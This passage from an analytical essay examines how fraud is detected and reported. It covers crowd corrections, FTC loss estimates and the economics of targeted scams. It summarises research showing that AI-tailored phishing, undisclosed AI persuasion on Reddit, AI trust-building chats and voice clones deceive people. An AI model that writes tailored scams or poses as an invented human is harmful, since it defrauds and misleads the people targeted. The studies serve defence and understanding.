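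Crowds also draw on the work of professional fact-checkers. Borenstein and colleagues found that 7 percent of English notes rated helpful linked to a fact-checking organization, compared with 1 percent of those rated unhelpful. Fact-checkers can justify spending an afternoon on a rumor that a million people have seen, but no fact-checking site will have an article about whether one building firm's supplier has changed banks.

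### Correcting replies

Users can correct the bank post without waiting for the algorithm by replying with a link to the old newspaper page, which anyone who opens the replies can read. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X*, examined 2.2 million replies to 1,841 misleading posts. They looked for replies that challenged the post with a reason or evidence, and excluded bare insults and replies that only said "fake news". They found that 99.4 percent of the posts received at least one such reply before anyone had written a note. The median time was about six minutes to the first correcting reply and 9.7 hours to the first proposed note.

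These numbers probably make the crowd look faster than it is. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to identify the correcting replies. In a test on 100 replies, it flagged 18 where people had found 15, so at least three of its flags were wrong. The posts averaged about 1,200 replies each, so even a post that nobody had corrected would probably have collected a few false flags, some of them early. In a stricter check, Zhang and colleagues counted only replies that linked to a fact-checking site. They found such replies on just 359 of the posts, and about half of these replies came before the first note.

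The model flagged replies that tried to correct the post, whether or not the correction was right. Even so, the median post had about 15 flagged replies by the time contributors typically wrote a note. False flags alone could not explain that many unless the post had hundreds of early replies. It seems safe to conclude that somebody usually objects to a widely seen falsehood long before a note appears. Other readers may not notice the objection, though, because a reply can be far down a long thread, whereas a note appears directly under the post.

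### What a crowd needs

Notes and replies depend on the same conditions. People must be able to see the same post and attach a correction to it. Several of them have to judge it independently, at least one must not be fooled, and the correction has to arrive before most of the harm is done. The call to the accounts clerk doesn't reliably meet any of these conditions.

| Condition | The bank post | The call to the clerk |
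|---|---|---|
| A shared public object | Everyone sees the same post, and a correction can sit beneath it | The sound is gone when the call ends, unless the clerk recorded it |
| Several independent viewers | A million people with different memories and opinions | One listener |
| Someone who isn't fooled | Very likely among so many people | Depends entirely on the clerk |
| Time before most of the harm | Hours or days, while the post spreads | Until the payment goes out, before five o'clock |

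The clerk could let a second person judge the call by describing it to a colleague. But the caller has a good reason to discourage that, and the colleague wouldn't hear the voice.

Public posts can fail some of these conditions too. The fake airline account that answers one traveler's complaint leaves a public reply, and contributors do look at replies. In Pilarski and Pröllochs's data, 6.6 percent of notes and 9.8 percent of requests concerned replies. But few people may see this one, and the traveler could hand over a card number within minutes. A note that appeared the next day would be too late to protect the traveler, the criminal's only target, though it could still warn others who found the account.

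### Forwarding private messages to a tipline

Tiplines bring some of the crowd's advantages to private messages. A fact-checking organization sets up an account on a service such as WhatsApp, and users forward it messages they doubt. If the fact-checkers have already checked the claim, they can reply at once. Otherwise they can investigate and keep the result for the next person who asks. This works even when messages are encrypted, because the recipient chooses to share them.

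Pilarski and Pröllochs mention a WhatsApp tipline that received large numbers of forwarded rumors during India's 2019 election. Users had already sent it much of the viral misinformation circulating in public WhatsApp groups. Fact-checkers can therefore use a tipline to see popular rumors inside a service whose owner can't read them.

The method suits the fake toll notice much better than the call to the clerk. If 100,000 people receive roughly the same notice, a few may forward it, and one answer will serve everyone who asks later. A fact-checker can recognize the fraud even if the criminal has reworded it. The clerk has no message to forward because the request came by phone. Even if it had come by email, a fact-checker would have no published claim to compare it with and would have to call the firm's supplier, which the clerk could do faster.

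Tipline staff might still recognize a familiar kind of story. If someone describes a video call in which a supposed police officer demanded money, staff can explain the "digital arrest" fraud without knowing anything about that particular call. But a person has to have doubts before contacting a tipline, just as they do before reporting a message to WhatsApp.

### Tailored replies that a public forum missed

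An experiment on Reddit shows that deception posted in public can go undetected. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change their minds. Some were written as if by invented people, including a trauma counselor. The forum's rules required users to disclose AI-written comments, and the researchers didn't ask its moderators or members for permission.

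The researchers randomly assigned posts on the Reddit forum r/changemyview to one of three kinds of AI reply. For generic replies, the model used only the post. For tailored replies, another model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their Reddit history. The third kind came from a model trained on earlier comments that had changed people's minds on the forum. The researchers measured persuasion by "deltas", which people on the forum can award to comments that change their view.

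The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* reports that the tailored comments earned a delta about 18 percent of the time, the generic ones 17 percent, those in the forum's own style 9 percent, and ordinary users' comments about 3 percent. The researchers dropped their plan to publish after the forum's moderators objected, so the draft was never peer reviewed. A delta is also an imperfect measure, since people may award one out of politeness, and ordinary users may put less effort into a comment than the researchers' system did.

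The difference between 18 and 17 percent is too small to show that tailoring made the comments more persuasive, but tailoring made a large difference in the phishing experiment described earlier. One possible reason is that people who post an opinion on r/changemyview have already explained what they believe and why, so even a generic reply can address those reasons.

The draft also reports that no user suggested that AI might have written the comments. Some readers may have kept suspicions to themselves, but the moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them after it had ended. The comments were public, and many independent readers had four months to notice the deception, but none had a reason to doubt them. Some viewers may know the history of an old photograph, but no one reading the forum could check whether an anonymous commenter had ever worked as a trauma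 counselor.

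## What happens to detection when only one person sees the message

The readers of r/changemyview missed a deception that was in front of them for four months, but a larger audience usually makes it more likely that somebody will report one. A simple formula shows how much more likely. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate for any real platform. Suppose each person who sees a deceptive item reports it with probability r, independently of everyone else. If n people see it, then:

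**Chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ**

If each viewer independently reports a message with probability r, the chance that none of n viewers reports it is (1 − r)ⁿ. The table uses r = 0.001, or an average of one report per thousand viewers.

| People who see the item (n) | Expected reports | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
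| 10,000 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 100,000 | 100 | Practically 100% |

A post with 100,000 viewers draws about 100 reports, so a platform could lose most of them and still learn of the problem. A message to one person has a one in a thousand chance of being reported. A public awareness campaign that made everyone ten times as likely to report would raise that chance only to 1 percent.

The formula overstates how much a large audience helps detection when all the viewers have the same blind spot. On r/changemyview, r was close to zero for every reader, so the number of readers hardly mattered. The formula also omits three factors that make matters worse for a lone target: who reports, whom a report protects, and what criminals do to keep their targets quiet.

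### Who does the reporting

When a fraud reaches many people, those who recognize it can report it on behalf of those who don't. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) collects fraud reports from the public, and according to its *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025), about 74 percent of the 2024 reports from people aged 60 and over mentioned no loss of money. Most of these presumably came from people who had recognized the fraud in time.

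If 10,000 of a post's 100,000 viewers believe it, the other 90,000 can still report it, but if a message has only one viewer and that person believes it, there is no one else to report it. A lone target who sees through the fraud may well report it, but the report then has the least harm to prevent because the target wasn't deceived.

Targets who believe the story have no reason to report anything until they discover the loss, which can take a long time. Most of the cryptocurrency investment fraud victims the FBI contacted in 2025 still didn't know about the fraud. Sometimes someone else has to discover it. One woman interviewed for Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) had posted that two of her cats were missing. A caller claiming to be from the sheriff's department transferred her to a supposed emergency vet, who wanted more than $780 for surgery on one of the cats. She said the callers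 had a perfect answer to every question. She found out only because her husband called the city police, who told him it was a scam.

### Whom a report protects

If each viewer has a 0.001 probability of reporting a public post, the first report comes after about 1,000 views on average. If the platform then removes the post immediately, the other 99,000 people in an audience of 100,000 never see it. A message written for one person has no later viewers, so reporting it can protect other people only if the criminal reuses something, such as a bank account.

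A fast report may still save some of the victim's own money. *Elder fraud losses hit $3B as investment scams surge 42%, FTC says* (Almazora, 2026) describes 680 reports of large losses that the FTC passed to the FBI in 2025. The FBI's recovery team was able to act on 200 of them, fewer than a third, which covered $18.7 million in losses. Banks froze more than $10.8 million of that money, over half.

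ASIS International, an association of security professionals, cites a survey in which 75 percent of victims who hadn't reported a scam thought that reporting it wouldn't help them get their money back. The economists Grosz and Raval (2023) point out that complaints help other people by giving investigators evidence and alerting the public to bad actors, while the person who complains may gain little. The benefit to others is also small when nobody else will encounter the same fraud.

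### Secrecy

The woman's husband could call the police because he knew about the cat. Criminals often try to stop victims from confiding in others. *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting* (Novak, 2026) describes a Michigan woman in her seventies who lost $175,000 to someone posing as the actor Johnny Depp. The criminals told her to keep the payments secret from her family. In other cases, according to Almazora, callers coach victims on what to tell bank employees. The employee then hears a false account from an honest customer and has little reason to object.

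Suppose a target would normally mention a strange request to three people, each with an even chance of objecting. The chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent. If the criminal persuades the target to tell nobody, that chance falls to zero. A criminal posing as a managing director can easily give a clerk a reason for silence, such as a confidential takeover.

Relatives do report frauds when they find out about them. The FTC found that someone else had filed about 16 percent of the 2024 reports concerning people aged 80 and over, compared with 2 to 4 percent for most younger groups. In the 80-and-over group, the median loss was $6,000 in reports filed by someone else and $1,650 overall. Relatives may notice only the larger losses, or may not bother to report the smaller ones.

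The FINRA Foundation, which funds research on investor protection, found that socially isolated people were more likely to respond to a scam and lose money. Its data, from 2017 and 2018, show only an association. Isolated people may lack someone to warn them, but they may also be more willing to talk to a stranger.

Shame can keep victims quiet after the criminal has gone. Fortune describes a man who lost $800,000 of his retirement savings and was too ashamed to tell most of his family.

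### How much fraud goes unreported

The FTC's complaint database, Consumer Sentinel, received about 3 million fraud reports in 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion, according to the FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). The agency also estimates total losses, including unreported ones. Its latest estimate, from October 2026, covers only people aged 60 and over. They reported losing about $3 billion in 2025, but the FTC estimates that they actually lost between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*). For adults of all ages, the FTC's estimate for 2024 is between $31.3 billion and $195.9 billion.

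These ranges are so wide because nobody knows how often people report large losses. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) used FTC surveys from 2005, 2011 and 2017, in which most losses were small. The median in the 2017 survey was $100. About 45 percent of victims had complained to someone other than family and friends, but only 4.8 percent had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organization that handles consumer complaints.

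In *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, Raval (2020) checked which victims in the customer records of nine companies pursued by the FTC appeared in Consumer Sentinel, so he didn't have to rely on people's memories. On average, 2.0 percent of victims had reported in cases where the average loss was under $1,000, and 6.7 percent in cases where it was higher.

The FTC divides reported losses by these rates. If $154 million represents 2 percent of all small losses, for example, the total is $7.7 billion. The table reconstructs both ends of the 2024 range from the FTC's rounded figures.

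| Loss per person | Reported losses | High estimate | Low estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $0.154 billion | $7.7 billion (2.0% reported) | $7.7 billion (2.0% reported) |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | $0.791 billion | $11.8 billion (6.7% reported) | $11.8 billion (6.7% reported) |
| $10,000 or more | $11.8 billion | $176 billion (6.7% reported) | $11.8 billion (100% reported) |
| **Total** | **$12.7 billion** | **About $196 billion** | **$31.3 billion** |

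The two estimates differ only in the row for losses of $10,000 or more, and none of Raval's nine cases had an average loss that large. The low estimate assumes that everyone who loses $10,000 tells the authorities, which can't be right because many victims don't know they have been defrauded. The high estimate assumes that someone who loses a house deposit is no more likely to report it than someone who loses $1,500, which also seems doubtful. If a quarter of the large losses were reported, the total would be about $67 billion.

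Gallup reached a similar figure for 2025 by a different method. In its survey of 5,173 US adults, 6 percent said a scammer had personally deceived them out of money that year, and Gallup estimated total losses of at least $68 billion. But that 6 percent is only about 300 people, so a few very large losses could change the estimate considerably. The survey also misses victims who haven't discovered the fraud. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* gives a much higher figure of $148.2 billion, which is the FBI's total for 2025 multiplied by 7.1. Using a single multiplier means assuming that people report large and small losses equally often, and nobody has good evidence for that.

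In the Gallup survey, 79 percent of victims had told at least one organization about the scam, but only 13 percent had told the FTC or federal law enforcement. The 13 percent is higher than Anderson's 4.8 percent, perhaps because Gallup asked about each household's costliest scam of the year, and the median loss was $500.

All these rates are well above the 0.1 percent in the illustration, as one would expect, because people who have lost money are much more likely to complain than strangers who scroll past a post. But at Raval's rates, at least 93 percent of victims never appear in the FTC's database, and the rest usually appear after they have paid.

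### Many private messages from one sender

The private messages treated so far as separate frauds are often part of one large campaign. Someone may contact 10,000 people one at a time, and although each of them sees only a single call or email, some will recognize the fraud. Among reports to the FTC from older people who lost no money, the largest share concerned phone calls, mostly from criminals posing as the government or as well-known businesses such as Amazon.

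Reports about separate messages help defenders find the campaign only if the defenders can tell that the messages belong together. Let q be the share of the 10,000 messages that they can link through something the criminal reused, such as a phone number, web domain, bank account or account with an AI company. A report about any linked message then leads to the other linked messages. For detection, the linked messages work like one public post with 10,000 × q viewers. The table again uses r = 0.001.

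| Share linked (q) | Linked messages | Chance of at least one report | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.1% | 0% |
| 1% | 100 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 63% | 26% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 99.3% | 96% |
| 100% | 10,000 | 99.995% | 99.95% |

The last column is there because a single complaint about a phone number could be made by mistake or out of a grudge, so a cautious company might wait for a second complaint before blocking the number.

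In this model, sending a message privately reduces n to one. Tailoring the message lowers r because fewer targets see through it. Tailoring also lowers q if defenders link messages by their wording, but not if they link them by bank account.

Criminals can also limit how many messages a single report exposes by rotating what they reuse. If they spread 1,000 messages evenly over ten phone numbers, the chance that somebody reports at least one is still 63 percent, but the first report exposes 100 messages instead of 1,000.

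Changing phone numbers and bank accounts costs money, which is one reason to expect thieves to reuse some of them. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), a Microsoft technical report, points out that a large-scale attack has to be profitable on average. Knowing the name of someone's dog might occasionally get a thief into a bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names would cost far more than it earned. Similarly, a new phone number and bank account for every victim could use up the profit from a fake toll notice. But a thief who expects to steal about $123,000, the average loss in business email compromise, can afford a new account for one clerk. The frauds that bring in the most per victim may therefore be the hardest to link to each other.

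### Nobody sees the whole campaign

Even when a criminal reuses a great deal, the evidence is usually scattered among several companies.

| What the criminal reuses | Who can see it | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Phone number | The phone company | What the caller said |
| Web domain | The domain registrar and email providers | Later phone calls and payments |
| Bank account | The bank that receives the money | The story that persuaded the victim to pay |
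| AI account | The AI company | Whether the user sent the text, and to whom |

Victims also report scams to different organizations. In a poll that ASIS International summarizes, 58 percent of victims had told their bank or card company, 45 percent the online platform where the scammer contacted them, 28 percent local or state police, and 15 percent federal law enforcement. Pape (2026), in *Banks see $68 billion in scam losses Washington misses*, calls banks and payment apps the country's "de facto scam-reporting system".

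Scattering reports matters most when they are rare. Suppose a defender facing the campaign with 1,000 linked messages needs two reports before acting. If all reports go to one place, the chance of getting at least two is 26 percent. If they are divided evenly among five organizations that don't share them, the chance that any organization gets at least two is about 8 percent.

Consumer Sentinel is meant to collect the reports in one place. It draws on nearly 180 sources, including the FBI, and more than 2,000 US law enforcers can search it. But companies contribute little directly. Microsoft and the money-transfer firms MoneyGram and Western Union sent 60,000 reports in 2025, equal to about 2 percent of the year's fraud reports. Apple, LinkedIn and the payment service Zelle only give their users a link to the FTC's reporting site, so a victim who has already complained to one of them has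 to report the fraud again there.

Investigators can sometimes link calls without knowing what anyone said. The FTC works with an industry group, state attorneys general and the federal communications regulator to trace illegal calls to the internet phone companies that let them into the US network. The FTC has sent warning letters to more than 30 of these companies and says this significantly disrupted the overseas scams. The method works for a call center that sends thousands of calls through the same company, but it would probably not pick out a single call to a clerk.

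Federal agencies don't yet agree on what to count as a scam. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, recommended in April 2025 that they develop a common definition of scams and a government-wide estimate of their scale. The FBI disagreed with both recommendations.

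## How AI lowers the cost of tailoring a fraud to one person

Until recently, tailoring a fraud to one person took so much work that it was likely to be profitable only against someone with access to a lot of money, such as a clerk who handles a building firm's invoices. AI can now do much of this work for a few cents, which could make tailored fraud profitable against people with much less to steal, such as those who are now sent generic fake toll notices.

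### Why most people received only generic scams

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, explained the older pattern in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010). Some attacks, such as mass phishing, are scalable, meaning that they cost almost the same however many people they reach. Others are targeted and take effort for each person. In a later paper, *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley expressed the difference in symbols. If C(N) is the cost of attacking N people, an attack is scalable when:

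**C(2N) ≪ 2 × C(N)**

The cost of a targeted attack, such as Herley's example of spear-phishing, rises in proportion to the number of targets. In a mass attack, doubling the number of targets costs far less than twice as much.

Targeted attackers reach far fewer people, so they have to take more from each one. Herley argued that they therefore need wealth that is visible to outsiders and concentrated among a few people. He noted that fewer than 2 percent of Americans had above-average wealth. The rest were seldom worth attacking individually, which helps explain why many people with poor security escaped harm.

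A simple condition shows when a targeted fraud breaks even:

**Gain per success > cost per target ÷ success rate**

Suppose a criminal spends $50 researching and writing to each target, and 2 percent of the targets pay. The criminal spends $2,500 for every success, so the fraud is profitable only if victims lose more than that on average. The table, which also uses invented figures, shows what happens when the work becomes cheaper.

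| Cost per target | Success rate | Gain needed per success |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 2% | $2,500 |
| $0.50 | 2% | $25 |
| $0.50 | 0.2% | $250 |

In the last row, the cheap messages work only a tenth as often as the expensive ones, but the criminal can still profit from victims with a tenth as much to lose. AI can therefore make these people worth targeting even if it is less persuasive than a skilled swindler.

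### Time spent on people who never pay

Someone may answer a swindler's messages for two weeks and then send no money. Herley's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012) calls such people the attacker's false positives, because they looked like victims and turned out not to be. Let d be the share of people who would pay, C the cost of attacking one person, and G the net gain from each success. Attacking everyone is profitable only if:

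**d > C ÷ (G + C)**

If 1 percent of people would pay, the net gain from a victim (G) has to be more than 99 times the cost of an attack (C). This is the same break-even condition as before, because G + C is what the criminal takes from a victim before subtracting the cost.

When attacking everyone would lose money, the criminal has to choose whom to attack. Herley assumed that attackers score people on whatever they can observe, such as occupation or address, and attack only those who score above a cutoff. As attacks get cheaper, the most profitable cutoff falls.

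In one of Herley's examples, the score ranks a randomly chosen potential victim above a randomly chosen other person 90 percent of the time. Suppose there are 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 would pay $1,000 each if attacked. The table applies Herley's model to two invented costs.

| | $100 per target | $10 per target |
|---|---|---|
| People the criminal attacks | About 1,600 | About 19,000 |
| People who pay | About 340 | About 820 |
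| Profit | About $177,000 | About $630,000 |

Cutting the cost to a tenth more than doubles the number of victims and multiplies the number of people attacked by almost twelve. Most of the additional targets never pay, so about 18,000 people who didn't fall for the fraud could now report it, up from fewer than 1,300. Their reports could help defenders, but only if somebody can link the messages to one another.

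Herley also used the model to answer the question in his title. Most people find a story about a Nigerian fortune ridiculous, so they don't reply, and the swindler spends time only on the few who might believe it. If software can handle the replies, the swindler has less reason to put doubters off, so opening messages could become more believable as well as more numerous.

### Which costs fall

AI reduces the costs of finding out about people and talking to them. It does much less about the costs of collecting the money.

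| Cost | Effect of AI |
|---|---|
| Research on the target | Software can search the web for a person and summarize the results |
| Writing | A language model can write a different message for each person |
| Translation | Criminals can work in languages they don't speak |
| Long conversation | A model can draft replies for a worker or send them itself |
| Imitation | A commercial service can copy a voice from a short recording |
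| Accounts to receive money | Little direct effect |
| Laundering | Little direct effect |
| Risk of arrest | Perhaps lower with fewer workers in one place, but payments still leave evidence |

Herley thought turning stolen access into money was much harder than getting the access. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud. Criminals therefore recruit money mules, some of them unwitting, to receive a reversible transfer and send the money on in a form the bank can't recover. A criminal can use each mule only once or twice before the transfers start to fail, so Herley identified recruitment as the main limit on the business of stealing bank passwords. Investment scammers avoid part of this problem by having victims send cryptocurrency, but they still have to launder it.

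These remaining costs limit how much AI can save. Suppose a criminal spends $1,000 for each successful fraud, $600 of it on finding and persuading victims and $400 on accounts and laundering. If AI cuts the $600 by 90 percent, the total falls to $460. Even if finding and persuading victims became free, each successful fraud would still cost $400.

### An experiment on 7,741 university employees

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* provides the best evidence on what AI tailoring costs and how well it works. The researchers tested personalized phishing on the staff of a German university as part of its phishing training. They searched the web for each employee's email address and found public information on 4,010 of the 7,741 employees.

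Most of these people received an email that AI had tailored to them. For each of 100 others, a senior researcher spent five minutes reading about the person and two minutes writing the email. The remaining employees received one of two generic emails, either a password reset message written by a person or a survey invitation written by AI.

| Email | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
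| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Tailored by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Tailored by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The paper gives a click rate of 10.0 percent for the emails tailored by AI because it divides clicks by the number of emails sent. The table divides by the number delivered throughout.

The human-tailored emails drew clicks more than twice as often as the AI-tailored ones, but they cost far more. The researchers estimate that they spent about $120 on 4,010 AI-tailored emails, or 3 cents each. At a hypothetical wage of $30 an hour, seven minutes of a human writer's work on one email would cost $3.50. Each click would then cost about $14.50 with the human writer and 29 cents with AI.

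The researchers ran small AI models on their own hardware to imitate an attacker who wanted to avoid commercial services. In a small trial with volunteers, a commercial model produced better profiles of the targets. More capable models would probably narrow the gap with the human writer.

The university had warned employees to expect phishing tests, which probably reduced clicks. It also exempted the emails from its spam filter, so the click rates measure only how people responded to emails that reached them. Both conditions applied to every group in the experiment, so they matter less for the comparison between tailored and generic emails.

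### How much of the difference came from tailoring

However, everyone who received a tailored email had public information online, while about 86 percent of those who received a generic email had none. People with public profiles may be more used to hearing from strangers, and so more likely to click on any email.

The researchers checked for this by sending generic emails to 600 people who did have public information. They divided people with public information into three groups by how much the AI had written about them.

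| Public information | Tailored by AI | Generic, written by AI | Generic, written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| High | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| None | Not sent | 3.2% | 4.0% |

People with public information about them clicked on the generic AI email about twice as often as people without it. Among those with public information, the six generic click rates averaged just under 6 percent, compared with 10.4 percent for tailored emails. Tailoring therefore seems to have multiplied clicks by about 1.8, rather than almost three. Compared with the generic AI email alone, it multiplied them by about 1.5.

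These smaller estimates are uncertain because each of the six generic rates comes from about 100 people and only a few clicks. The emails also differed in subject. Many tailored emails were about conferences or research collaborations, which may interest an academic more than a survey or a password reset, even without personal details. Tailoring probably helped, but less than the headline figure suggests.

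The people with the most public information were the least likely to click on a tailored email. The researchers found that when the AI had more material, it paraphrased more and used fewer concrete details. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where two of them work, recommends making personal information harder to link to individuals. Doing so could stop an attacker from tailoring an email at all, but the results don't suggest that each additional fact makes the fraud more effective.

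### Fluency without tailoring

In the university experiment, the generic AI email did no better than the generic human one, so fluent AI writing didn't increase clicks by itself. Earlier, *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) compared AI-written and human-written phishing emails on about 9,000 employees of another university. Its AI emails could match the human ones, according to *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*.

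Both comparisons used competent human writers, so a criminal who writes poor English could gain much more from a language model. But for criminals who already write well, or who copy a real company's emails, AI mainly helps by making tailoring cheap.

An earlier trial had suggested that AI could already tailor emails as well as experts. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) reported click rates of 54 percent for both expert-written and fully automated emails and 56 percent for AI emails that a person had helped with, compared with 12 percent for a control group. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), adds that the system's profiles of its targets were accurate in 88 percent of cases.

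That trial had 101 participants in four groups, so one person could change a group's click rate by about four percentage points. It showed early on that automated spear-phishing could work, but it was too small to show that AI and human experts were equally good at it.

### When personal details help and when they don't

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) tested how much detail a convincing message needs. They asked 180 working Americans for their job title, their responsibilities, a coworker's first name and a project they shared. A language model then wrote phishing emails using different amounts of this information. Each participant, knowing the emails were simulated, rated about eight of them and said what they would do with each.

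| Information available to the AI | Convincingness, from 0 to 100 | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also a coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

Only the emails with the most information clearly increased the share of people who said they would open the link. A criminal might find a job title on a public website, but learning about a shared project could require access to somebody's mailbox. The participants supplied accurate details themselves, so the study shows what tailoring can do once a criminal has good information, but not how easily criminals can get it.

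Details that didn't fit made people suspicious. One participant received an email about lesson plans and pointed out, "I don't do lesson plans". Others objected that a coworker would have used a workplace chat or phoned them. In 58 of the 62 comments about the choice of channel, participants said it made the message less convincing. A tailored fraud can therefore fail because the criminal doesn't know how the office works, even if they know the target's job.

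Tailoring also seems to make people less likely to report a fraud, even when they don't fall for it. Among those who wouldn't open the link, the share who chose to report the email fell from 37 percent for emails tailored with the least information to 28 percent for those tailored with the most, while more people chose to delete it. Across all ratings, reporting fell from about 25 percent to 16 percent. These are stated intentions in a survey about phishing, so real reporting rates would be much lower. But if the same pattern holds in real inboxes, defenders are less likely to hear about tailored messages.

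### Messages built from social media posts

Criminals can also find personal details on social media. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) collected 3,268 public posts from 200 Instagram profiles and used five language models to write 17,916 phishing emails based on the posts. Each email cost less than one cent. Ten to fifteen posts supplied most of the useful information about a person. A typical email used only one or two real details, such as a hobby or a recent trip, and the model made up the rest.

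The researchers never sent these emails to the people they were about. They asked 70 other people to each rate some harmless emails, along with either real phishing emails or a small selection of the AI emails.

On a suspicion scale from 1 to 5, the fraudulent AI emails averaged 2.75 and the real phishing emails 4.44. Raters who saw the AI emails gave the harmless ones 3.11, so on average they found the AI emails less suspicious than the harmless ones. But the harmless emails came from the archives of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001, and a stranger's old office email may look odd without any context.

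This experiment shows that AI can write phishing emails that look less suspicious than many real ones. It can't show how much of the improvement came from personal details, because it had no generic AI emails for comparison. Better writing could explain much of the difference, since an automated assessment found natural language in almost all of the AI emails but only 51 percent of the real phishing emails. The raters also couldn't tell whether the personal details were correct, while a real target would notice an invented friend or a trip that never happened.

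### Weeks of conversation

Romance-baiting is a form of cryptocurrency investment fraud in which the criminal first befriends or courts the victim by text for weeks, so writing one email is a small part of the work. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around such operations in Southeast Asia. Most were low-level workers, mainly survivors of human trafficking.

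In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 percent of the staff made first contact with targets or built their trust. This work was mostly text chat, and managers gave the workers scripts to copy. A language model could do much of it, though other divisions may split the work differently.

All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onward said they used ChatGPT every day. Workers used it to polish and translate messages and to draft replies. Some groups were trying to use AI so that one worker could handle several conversations at once. But nobody reported that AI had taken over the whole trust-building stage, and insiders said trafficked workers still cost less than access to a model.

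AI makes fraud cheaper, but it saves less money for a criminal who forces people to work than for one who pays wages. This may have changed since these interviews, as models have improved and police have raided more compounds. Gressel and colleagues also point out that replacing workers with software would leave fewer people and buildings for the police to find.

Managers didn't trust low-level workers with the last stage. Once a target was ready to invest, senior staff took over the conversation, ran the fake trading platform and arranged the laundering. The researchers expect people to keep doing this work, because one mistake could waste weeks of preparation.

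### Could AI build the trust itself?

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether AI could build trust. They told volunteers, mostly from a university community, that the study was about online relationships and involved chatting with two people for a week. One partner was a person with six hours of training, and the other was an AI system. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

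Of the 22 volunteers who finished, 46 percent installed the app for the AI and 18 percent for the human. They also said they trusted the AI more, and they sent it most of their messages. Several described it as a good listener. A few suspected it was a machine, but nearly all of them accepted its excuses.

The difference in installations amounts to about six people. The AI also recommended a productivity app while the human recommended a puzzle game, so some volunteers may simply have preferred one app. The human partners weren't experienced swindlers, and they chatted as part of their ordinary jobs. A real scam worker may have months of practice and face punishment for missing a quota.

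The volunteers had agreed to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas real targets can stop replying at any time, and many do so early. The experiment is therefore good evidence that AI can hold a friendly conversation for a week without most people realizing it is AI, but much weaker evidence that AI is better than a professional swindler. Installing a free app is also a much smaller commitment than sending someone your savings.

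### Recognizing a copied voice

The accounts clerk has to decide whether the voice on the phone belongs to the managing director. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested a similar judgment in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. They used a commercial service to copy the voices of 220 people, then played pairs of recordings to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both.

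When listeners compared a real recording with a clone of the same speaker, they said "same person" about 80 percent of the time. For two people with similar voices, the typical listener said "same" in only 11 percent of cases, so listeners weren't simply saying yes to everything.

Newer results are less alarming but still bad for the clerk. *VIPBench* (2026) tested 1,290 listeners and found that they mistook a cloned voice for its source speaker about 59 percent of the time, and mistook two different real speakers for the same person about 26 percent of the time. Because the earlier and newer tests used different recordings and listeners, the lower rate for clones doesn't mean that clones have become worse or people better at spotting them.

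Listeners also struggle when asked directly whether a voice is artificial. In a separate test with 300 people, Barrington and colleagues found that listeners correctly identified 60.8 percent of clones and 67.4 percent of real voices, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

For *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025), Lavan, Irvine and colleagues made voice clones from about four minutes of each person's speech. In one experiment, 50 listeners judged 58 percent of the clones and 62 percent of the real voices to be human, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers had removed breaths and other noises from all the recordings, which may have taken away some useful clues.

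The listeners in these tests didn't know the speakers. The clerk may have heard the managing director speak hundreds of times, which could make a clone easier to detect. But unlike the clerk, the listeners were concentrating on the voices and weren't being told to make a payment before five o'clock.

Talking for longer may help. In a follow-up with 30 listeners, Barrington and colleagues found that the typical listener judged 77 percent of unscripted clips correctly and 57 percent of scripted ones. The researchers suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions. Even at 77 percent, though, the clerk would be wrong almost a quarter of the time. Brief training may not solve the problem either. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026), training changed how listeners' brains responded to artificial speech but didn't make them better at identifying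 it.

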